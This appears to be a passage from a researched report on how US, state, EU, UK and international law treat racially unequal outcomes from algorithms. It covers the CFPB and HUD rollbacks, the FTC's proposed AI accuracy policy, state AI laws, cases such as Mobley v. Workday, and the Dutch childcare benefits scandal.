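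The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). On May 27, the National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., with three other organisations, including SolasAI, which sells software that tests models for bias. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB has broken with fifty years of consistent authority and that the agency itself acknowledges the changes are likely to increase credit discrimination, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

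Neither case is likely to be decided quickly. The plaintiffs in Washington did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). According to the same commentary, the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims.

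A borrower turned down for a car loan could still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. But the Act also protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender would probably invoke that protection, so the borrower could lose even if the court agreed that the Act covers disparate impact.

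The rule may change lenders' behaviour more through federal examinations than through lawsuits, because lenders searched for less discriminatory models mainly to satisfy examiners. Cooley notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair lending examinations.

### The housing rule

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out how such claims work in a 2013 regulation. It revised the regulation in 2020 and restored the original in 2023, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete the regulation, but it does not appear to have made the repeal final by early December.

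Under HUD's rules, a plaintiff has to show that a particular practice caused a difference in outcomes between groups, and the landlord or lender can then justify the practice. HUD (2026) therefore overstates its case when it argues that the rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed. HUD has a stronger argument that courts, "not a Federal agency", should interpret this part of the Fair Housing Act, as quoted in NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. Three months later, the CFPB did the opposite and wrote its own reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into a regulation.

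The ACLU and the Impact Fund (2026) oppose the repeal and call the existing rule an effective way to fight policies that only appear neutral. A repeal would not end private claims, because the Supreme Court based them on the Act itself. But each court would have to decide details such as who must prove that a tenant-screening company could have used a less discriminatory score, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree.

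### Can correcting a disparity deceive customers?

The FTC has taken aim at state law from another direction. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to propose a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' outputs, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

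1. AI companies have led customers to expect outputs that serve the customers' own aims as accurately as the technology allows.
2. A company that trains its system to pursue some other aim, without telling customers, misleads them.
3. A wish to comply with a state discrimination law does not excuse the deception.
4. Section 5 may therefore override a state law that requires it.

Ordinary mistakes by a model would not count as deception. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently, though a line buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

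The proposal carries out Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how federal law could override state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs". An earlier order, 14319, barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The comment period on the FTC's proposal closed on July 31, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

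Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* describes the concern that a company might suppress a correct result to avoid an unequal one. For example, if the employer using Screener A advanced 100 more Black applicants, picked at random from those it had rejected, the share of correct decisions would fall from 84% to about 80%. A vendor that built such an adjustment into its software and still advertised the best possible predictions would mislead its customers.

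But the unadjusted output is often not the accurate one. Changing the hospital program's target made it better at finding sick patients, and Screener B has a smaller racial gap than Screener A without making more mistakes. Reducing the disparity did not require a false answer in either case. It is hard even to say what a language model's unadjusted output would be, since developers have already shaped its answers by training it on human preferences.

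The FTC could reply that it objects only to hidden aims, but an employer that buys screening software presumably expects it to comply with discrimination law, so a correction made for that purpose may not contradict the employer's expectations. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* suggests that a company could disclose to users that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they expect. That notice would be untrue for a developer that had corrected a bad prediction target, because the correction would not have put compliance ahead of accuracy.

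The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objects that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that the FTC is trying to bypass Congress by threatening companies that obey those laws. Even a final policy statement would mainly announce how the FTC plans to use its powers. A court would still have to decide whether a particular state law conflicts with the FTC Act.

### Colorado replaces its duty to avoid discrimination

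States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever federal agencies do. On September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

Colorado went further than any other state in 2024, when it passed its Artificial Intelligence Act. The act required developers of high-risk systems, and the companies that use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact. Companies using the systems also had to assess them regularly for that risk. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in 2026.

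Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and covers software that has more than a trivial influence on decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. New York City's audit law is much narrower because it covers only hiring tools, and only if the tool's score dominates the decision.

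If the employer that uses Screener A were in Colorado, it would have to tell applicants about the software before using it. It would also have to describe the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days of rejecting someone. The applicant could ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a trained person reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer would need the power to overrule the software and could not simply accept its output.

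The applicant would not learn of Screener A's racial gap from any of this. The Act doesn't require the employer to calculate selection rates, and a human reviewer who looks at one file at a time is unlikely to notice the gap, which appears only in the totals. Many health providers are exempt from these duties except as employers, so if a hospital's program passes over a patient, the patient might get only a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technology.

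Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work for fiscal year 2026–27, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The Act does help people who sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. It confirms that both the employer and the developer can be liable, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the customer used the software as the developer intended and the software materially influenced the decision. Contracts that shift liability for one company's own discrimination onto the other are generally void, so a developer can't use its standard terms to make employers pay for the developer's discrimination.

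In its proposal, the FTC treats this shared liability as pressure on developers to distort their outputs. But the Act does not require developers to alter outputs. A developer that feared liability could instead fix a faulty target or show that its predictions are relevant to the job.

### Illinois, California and New Jersey

The other three states kept or added rules about effects.

| State | Decisions covered | Main requirement |
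|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from January 2026 | Employment | Employers must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell workers when they use AI |
| California, from October 2025 | Employment | Existing discrimination law applies to automated tools, and employers must keep the tools' data for four years |
| New Jersey, from December 2025 | Employment, housing, home lending, public accommodations and contracting | Organisations must be able to justify practices with a disparate impact, including the use of automated tools |

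Illinois also forbids employers to use zip codes "as a proxy" for race and other protected characteristics. The wording leaves room to dispute whether the ban covers a model that scores applicants by their distance from the office, which may provide much of the same information. An employer could also argue that it used zip codes to predict how long people would stay, not as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

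California's regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but a judge may consider whether an employer tested its tool, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that found Screener A's ratio of 0.6 and fixed the cause would have a better defence than one that never tested, and an employer that found the ratio and did nothing might have the worst defence of the three.

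New Jersey's rule has drawn the strongest opposition. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the lenders' trade group sued in federal court on September 3. The association says the rule lets plaintiffs rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and does not require them to show that a disparity is large or statistically significant. If so, a lender might have to justify its standards because of a disparity that chance could easily explain.

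The association says that in housing and home lending, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative would meet its needs. That could be a heavy burden for a lender that uses machine learning, because retraining a model often produces a version with a slightly smaller racial gap. A court could ease this burden by accepting a reasonable search for alternatives as proof.

The association argues that lenders' surest way to avoid liability is to take race into account, which federal law forbids in credit decisions. Lenders have other options, such as dropping a credit standard that doesn't predict repayment or collecting evidence that it does. But checking every underwriting and pricing rule for disparities costs money even when the lender has done nothing wrong. As of September 4, when Romero wrote, no judge had ruled. The association claims that the state's rule violates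 equal protection and that federal law overrides the rule. The equal protection claim is the greater threat to other states, because a ruling on that ground could undermine their disparate impact laws too.

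## What has happened when AI discrimination claims reached courts and regulators?

Most resolved US discrimination claims over algorithms ended in settlements, so courts have said little about how to prove such claims. In their 2025 survey, Chien and colleagues found 15 legal actions, none of which had led to a court ruling that an algorithm discriminated by race.

They searched two legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, up to May 16, 2025. They reviewed 88 results and discarded those in which the algorithm or the discrimination was incidental. They also searched the web and looked closely at a decade of FTC actions, because such databases miss many trial court and agency records. The list is still incomplete, because agencies and state courts keep separate records and publish only some of them.

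Nine of the 15 actions involved race. The survey's full table lists seven of the 15 as settled and five as pending. The other three are a dismissed lawsuit, a closed one and an inquiry that found no violation. (The table counts a mortgage suit against Navy Federal Credit Union as settled, but the paper's text calls it ongoing.)

Investigators commonly struggled to find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, trace bias through linked scores, measure disparate impact, get company records and establish the race of the people affected. In a suit over Allstate's use of credit scores to price insurance, possible class members could not be notified because the insurer kept no record of customers' race. The Navy Federal plaintiffs had an easier start because mortgage lenders must report data on their loans, and a federal regulator had already used those data to study racial gaps at credit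 unions.

### Tenants, students and homeowners

In 2022, rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords. They argued that SafeRent's score relied on credit scores, which tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants, and did not account for how housing vouchers reduce a landlord's losses from missed payments. For example, if a tenant has a 10% chance of missing a $1,500 rent payment, the landlord can expect to lose $150 a month. If a voucher pays $1,100 of that rent, the expected loss falls to $40.

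The statistical part of the argument against SafeRent relied on a racial difference in credit scores and used no metric from the fairness literature. Checking calibration might not have exposed the problem, because a score could predict missed payments equally well for every race and still overstate how much money a landlord could lose by renting to a voucher holder. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores applicants with vouchers, so no court decided whether its scores were discriminatory.

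In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested the model for disparate impact. No court ruled on these allegations. Such a model can score two people with the same income and credit history differently because former students of their colleges repaid loans at different rates. The alleged harm was a disparity in approvals and loan terms, which is closer to what demographic parity measures than to what any error-based metric measures.

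Homeowners suing State Farm say its claims software predicted more fraud from Black customers and so subjected them to more scrutiny. Their 2022 complaint drew on a survey of about 800 policyholders, comparing how often Black and white customers faced delays and extra paperwork. A survey like this can show that Black customers faced more of both, but not that software caused the difference. The company's records could show how often it flagged honest claims from each group, which would allow a comparison of false positive rates. A judge let the case go forward in September 2023, and it was still pending when Chien and colleagues finished their search.

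### What the Apple Card regression could show

The New York State Department of Financial Services had much better access when it investigated the Apple Card, after customers complained in 2019 that it gave women worse credit terms. The department used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. A simple version for credit limits is

limit = a + b × woman + c₁ × income + c₂ × credit score + …

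where "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If b is close to zero, women and men with the same finances get similar limits. In 2021 the department reported no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the card's customer service and transparency. For each person who had complained, the bank could point to factors such as income, debt or missed payments that explained its decision.

The result of this method depends heavily on which factors the investigator controls for. Suppose a bank sets every limit at 20% of income, and its female applicants earn $50,000 on average while its male applicants earn $70,000. The average limits differ by $4,000, but b is zero once the regression includes income. An investigator who controls for income assumes that the bank may use it, although a disparate impact case would normally leave that question to the second step. That assumption is easy to defend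 for income but would be much harder to defend for the default rate at someone's college. The test resembles demographic parity among people with similar finances, and it does not compare error rates.

### Meta's settlement used a metric

The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta came closest to adopting a fairness metric. The department alleged that Facebook's software delivered housing ads unequally by race and sex, even among users eligible to see them. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system that reduces the difference in race and sex between an ad's eligible audience and the people who see it. The system estimates users' race from surnames and addresses with a privacy-protecting version of BISG.

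The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the difference had to be 10% or less for 81.0% of the covered advertisements when measured by estimated race, and for 91.7% when measured by sex.

This target is a lenient form of demographic parity. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 users eligible to see an advertisement are Black, and 220 of the 1,000 users it reaches are Black. Black users make up 30% of the eligible audience and 22% of the actual one, an 8-point difference that meets the target. But the advertisement reached 7.3% of eligible Black users and 11.1% of the others, a ratio of 0.66, which would fail the four-fifths rule if this were hiring. Meta could also shrink the difference without helping any Black user find a home, by showing the advertisement to fewer of the other users.

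### False alarms at Rite Aid

The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid was based on errors made by the pharmacy chain's face recognition system. Rite Aid had loaded low-quality pictures of suspected shoplifters into the system, which alerted staff to matches. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days. The FTC alleged that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years.

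The FTC sued under its power to stop unfair business practices, so it did not need the three steps of disparate impact or the equalized odds metric, even though false positives are one half of that metric. It compared stores in different neighbourhoods, which let it find a racial pattern without knowing each shopper's race. Worse cameras in some stores could explain part of the difference. That might make causation harder to prove in a discrimination suit, but a company that wrongly accuses customers because of bad cameras can still be treating them unfairly.

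### Can a software vendor be liable?

*Mobley v. Workday* may settle more legal questions than any of these other cases. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and had been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

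Workday replied that it only supplies software, while Title VII covers employers and employment agencies. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed. Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin reasoned that a company becomes such an agent when employers hand it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries out the task.

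Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If the employers that buy it don't know this, they do not intend to discriminate, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law covered the vendor. However, a vendor is not an agent if its software merely applies criteria the employer chose, as a spreadsheet does. Lin rejected a separate claim that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

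At this stage Mobley did not need statistics comparing racial groups. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court relied on the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that help put the rejections in context. The plaintiffs say that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If every application had that chance and the results were independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be

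(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. But the results are not independent, since someone who is a poor match for one job is often a poor match for similar ones. With so many applicants, some would also have such a streak by luck. The rejections were a reason to investigate, but they could not show that race was the cause.

### Which race claims remain

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). That left a disparate impact claim under Title VII on behalf of Black applicants, and the plaintiffs later added a race claim under California law. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its tools are not trained to use or identify race. The plaintiffs answer that a CV can reveal race indirectly. Mobley's, for example, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men.

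The group that Lin provisionally approved in May 2025 covers only applicants aged 40 and over. This limit is procedural and does not mean that the evidence on age was stronger. The federal age discrimination law uses a process from wage law that lets people join a lawsuit by signing up. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that plaintiffs at this early stage need only plausibly allege that they were subject to a common policy, and that the sole consequence of approval is a notice inviting others to join. Title VII has no such process, so Black applicants who want to sue as a group must meet the stricter requirements for a class action.

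The order also describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that the tool doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin thought a "low" rating could count as denying a recommendation. The parties still had to decide which ratings would count that way. Their decision would affect any selection rate, because counting only "strong" as a favourable result could produce a different racial gap from counting both "strong" and "good".

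The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley before it abandoned disparate impact. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never sued over an employer's use of AI. Its 2022 suit against the tutoring company iTutor concerned software that allegedly used a fixed rule, rather than a prediction, to reject women over 55 and men over 60.

### The 2026 rulings

The ruling with the greatest effect on the evidence denied the plaintiffs Workday's own bias-testing data. The court held that attorney-client privilege protects the data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (June 1). Privilege encourages companies to test candidly with their lawyers, but it also means that the plaintiffs have to measure any disparity themselves, from records that may not include applicants' race.

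On June 22, Lin allowed the claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to bring claims under California law. Lin dismissed a new race claim by FaithLinh Rowe, who is Asian American, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. The court did not consider whether the tools disadvantage Asian applicants.

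In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a March ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), an appeal at that point would not "materially advance" the end of the case.

The plaintiffs asked the court on September 14 to let them bring class actions that would include Black applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the three disputed features came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion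 on causation, which a disparate impact claim requires.

Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is reasonable, but it is a weak test of the software's effect because most applications fail anyway. Suppose the feature cut Black applicants' chance of an offer from 8% to 4%. They would still be rejected or hear nothing 96% of the time with the feature and 92% of the time without it, and that difference would be hard to detect from a few people's accounts. A better test would compare selection rates by race at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

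Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If Lin approves a class of Black applicants, they could try to prove a racial disparity together, but Lin would not have decided whether one exists.

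## How do European and human rights standards judge racially unequal outcomes?

European law can treat a racially unequal outcome as discrimination without proof of intent, and it does so in more areas of life than US law. The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers work, education, health care, social security, housing and other goods and services. Its ban on indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of the US doctrine of disparate impact. But victims often wait years for a result and may get little from it.

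### The test in the directive

Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless there is an objective justification. A case has two stages:

1. The person complaining presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Statistics can help but are not essential.
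2. The burden of proof then moves to the other side. To justify the practice, it must show a legitimate aim and a means of achieving it that is appropriate (it works) and necessary (nothing less harmful would do).

Screener A's 20-point gap in selection rates could well be enough for the first stage. The employer would then have to show that the screener identifies good workers and that the employer needs this screener to find them. A European employer has to show that no alternative with a less discriminatory effect was available, while in the US the applicant has to produce one, such as Screener B.

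The directive's test is what a practice "would" do, so a court need not wait for the harm to happen. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that this allows a system to be assessed before anyone uses it.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of race. Apart from a few exceptions written into the law, nothing justifies it.

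### Electricity meters in a Roma district

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained how the test applies to a proxy in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company, CHEZ, had put every meter in the district on pylons at a height of six to seven metres, while it put meters elsewhere at 1.7 metres. Nikolova suspected that CHEZ was overcharging her, but she could not read her meter to check. CHEZ said it had placed the meters that high to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

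The company had sorted customers by district, not ethnicity, but the court held that this could still be direct discrimination if the residents' Roma origin was the reason for the policy. The Bulgarian court could infer that reason because CHEZ used the high meters only in Roma districts, had said in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering, and offered no evidence of the tampering on the ground that it was "common knowledge". Nikolova told the court that she was not Roma, but she could still complain because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours.

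If ethnicity was not the reason, the policy could still be indirect discrimination. The court said a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious. The practice only has to affect people of one origin in considerably greater proportions.

The EU court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that high meters probably worked. But CHEZ had to prove how much tampering there had been and why a major risk remained. The policy would also fail if a less restrictive method was available, and other companies had already moved their meters back down. Even if no other method worked as well, the Bulgarian court had to weigh the benefit against the insult to a whole district, most of whose residents had done nothing wrong. The EU court thought the policy looked impossible to justify but left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. The Bulgarian court never ruled because CHEZ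 agreed to lower the meters first, according to the Open Society Foundations, which fund human rights work.

Title VII has no such final weighing step, so a US employer with a valid need and no suitable alternative wins no matter how severe the harm is. A US shopkeeper with Nikolova's complaint would probably fail earlier, because no federal disparate impact law clearly covers a shop's electricity supply.

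The directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and most lawyers think it leaves out much of policing. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that it also does not protect people from disadvantage based on income. A model that penalises poverty can therefore be challenged as racial discrimination only if someone can show that it disadvantages a racial or ethnic group more than others.

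### Why no metric can run this test

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that a developer cannot turn this test into code. European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how widely the challenged rule applies, how serious the harm is and what evidence counts. The law sets no general threshold like 80%. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and consider it deliberate and mostly valuable, since only courts and regulators have the democratic authority to make such choices. The drawback is that courts in different countries protect people unequally, and a developer can pick whichever metric makes the system look fairest.

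They found two kinds of comparison in the case law. Let D be the protected group's share of the people who were disadvantaged, and A its share of those who were not.

Demographic disparity: D > A

Negative dominance: D > 50% > A

The second test grew out of sex discrimination cases, where each group is about half the population. It works badly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a rule harms all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones. Black employees are half of those harmed, not a majority, so the rule passes even though it harms 100% of Black employees and only 10% of white employees.

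Wachter and colleagues therefore prefer the first test, with one addition. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, makes the same comparison among people who share some relevant attribute R:

D_R > A_R

For example, suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply to a company that is hiring drivers and managers.

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black share of those selected (A) | Black share of those rejected (D) |
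|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Manager | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Both jobs | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 30% | 59% |

Overall, Black applicants are 30% of those selected and 59% of those rejected. Within each job the two shares are equal, so the disparity arises because more Black applicants sought the job that few people get. The same thing happened in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. In data from six departments, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. Adjusting for the department they applied to changed these figures to 42% and 40%.

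Like demographic parity, this measure doesn't require knowing who would have done the job well. Companies would report the size of the disparity instead of a pass or fail result.

The main difficulty is choosing R. Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on a proxy can hide a disparity, and the Bulgarian case is an extreme example. Within each district, Roma and non-Roma customers had their meters at the same height, so a court that conditioned on district would have found no disparity, even though the choice of districts was the whole complaint. Someone first has to decide that the job a person applied for is a fair basis for comparison and a district is not, which is close to deciding whether the practice is justified.

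Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that courts must make this choice, and that the companies running these systems may be the only ones able to produce the figures. Evidence of a disparity, however measured, addresses only the first stage of a case. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, past rulings give little guidance on the second stage because they are few and varied.

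### What the AI Act adds

Discrimination law mostly works through complaints, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on developers before anyone complains. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits, must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as hiring tools. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The EU said it delayed the duties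 partly because technical standards were late.

The amendment also widened a permission to use racial data. Europe's data protection law normally restricts such data heavily, which makes it hard to calculate even a selection rate. Under the new Article 4a, both the developers of AI systems and the organisations that use them may process racial data to find and correct bias, on strict conditions:

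- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation protects the data, limits who can see them and does not pass them to anyone else.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

The EU's data protection authorities had urged in January 2026 that such use remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The article permits bias checks for systems that are not high-risk but does not require them.

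US law has no comparable provision for AI, although US developers can generally measure outcomes by race. But Article 4a doesn't settle what a developer may do with the results. Separate thresholds for each race would probably be direct discrimination unless they fell under the directive's exception for positive action.

Grazioso and colleagues note that the AI Act does not specify how to measure bias. Ceccon and colleagues add that it remains unclear which biases count and how much checking is enough. A provider could test only for equal error rates and say it had checked for bias, but a court might later examine selection rates.

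### Britain's duty to find out

The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 has a similar rule on indirect discrimination, which allows a practice that is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than white colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they had to show that the test caused the gap, but did not have to explain why. Someone challenging an opaque model could rely on the same reasoning.

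The Equality Act also requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to police who scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. The court ruled that the police had broken the law because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Edward Bridges, the civil liberties campaigner who brought the case, did not have to prove that it was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data for commercial reasons, but the court said this did not relieve the police of their duty. Having an officer check each match was not enough either. The court also ruled that the police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where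 to use the cameras.

*Bridges* has no close US parallel, since US law rarely penalises an agency just for failing to test. But the duty of "due regard" governs process and does not require a particular result. After the National Physical Laboratory's test, for example, British police chiefs had to seriously consider the racial effect of their search software, but the duty did not by itself determine which threshold they should choose.

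### "Purpose or effect" in the UN convention

The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, which the United Nations adopted in 1965, defines discrimination as distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin that have the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of human rights. Governments must change laws and policies that have this effect.

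The United States ratified the convention in 1994 but declared that its provisions were not self-executing, so people cannot rely on them directly in US courts. It has therefore accepted an effects standard under international law, while its own constitutional law requires proof of discriminatory purpose.

The convention's expert committee applied the convention to algorithms in General Recommendation 36 (2020), on racial profiling by law enforcement. The committee warned of feedback loops in systems trained on biased policing data. It recommended that governments assess the human rights impact of face recognition before using it, be open about their use of profiling algorithms, and let independent experts examine those algorithms. The committee's recommendations are influential but not binding, and it cannot enforce them.

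### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for the poorest families. From 2013 its tax office used a risk model with self-learning elements to pick out applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that when an application scored high, the office suspended payments and an official reviewed the file. A missing signature could be enough for the office to reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence and refused repayment by instalments. Poor families owed the most because they had received the most, and some lost their homes.

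One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had still held records of 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2018, though it should have deleted them in 2014. The authority called this processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports. A parliamentary committee later found an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned.

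Nationality is an awkward basis for a race claim. The directive excludes it, and the UN convention does not apply to distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, although its committee says that these must still be proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, avoided the problem by looking at effects. It compared people of foreign and Dutch descent among everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018, as an article published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, explains. For each enforcement process it calculated

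odds ratio = (selected / not selected, foreign descent) / (selected / not selected, Dutch descent)

| Process | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Rule for high benefits with high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| "Calculator" | 1.69 | 1.19 |

With an odds ratio of 8.39, how many times as likely selection was depends on how often the model selected people of Dutch descent. If it selected 1% of them, it would select about 7.8% of people of foreign descent, or 7.8 times as many. If it selected 20%, it would select about 68% of people of foreign descent, only 3.4 times as many. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported a smaller number from the same study, that across all supervision, parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected.

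The Institute had no legal threshold, so it set its own. If the two groups were the same size, a ratio of 3.52 would mean that 78 of every 100 people selected were of foreign descent. The Institute considered a shift of more than 25 percentage points from an even split significant. The "calculator" produced a smaller shift, but the Institute considered that significant too because the disadvantage lasted for years. Wachter and colleagues describe this kind of case-by-case judgement.

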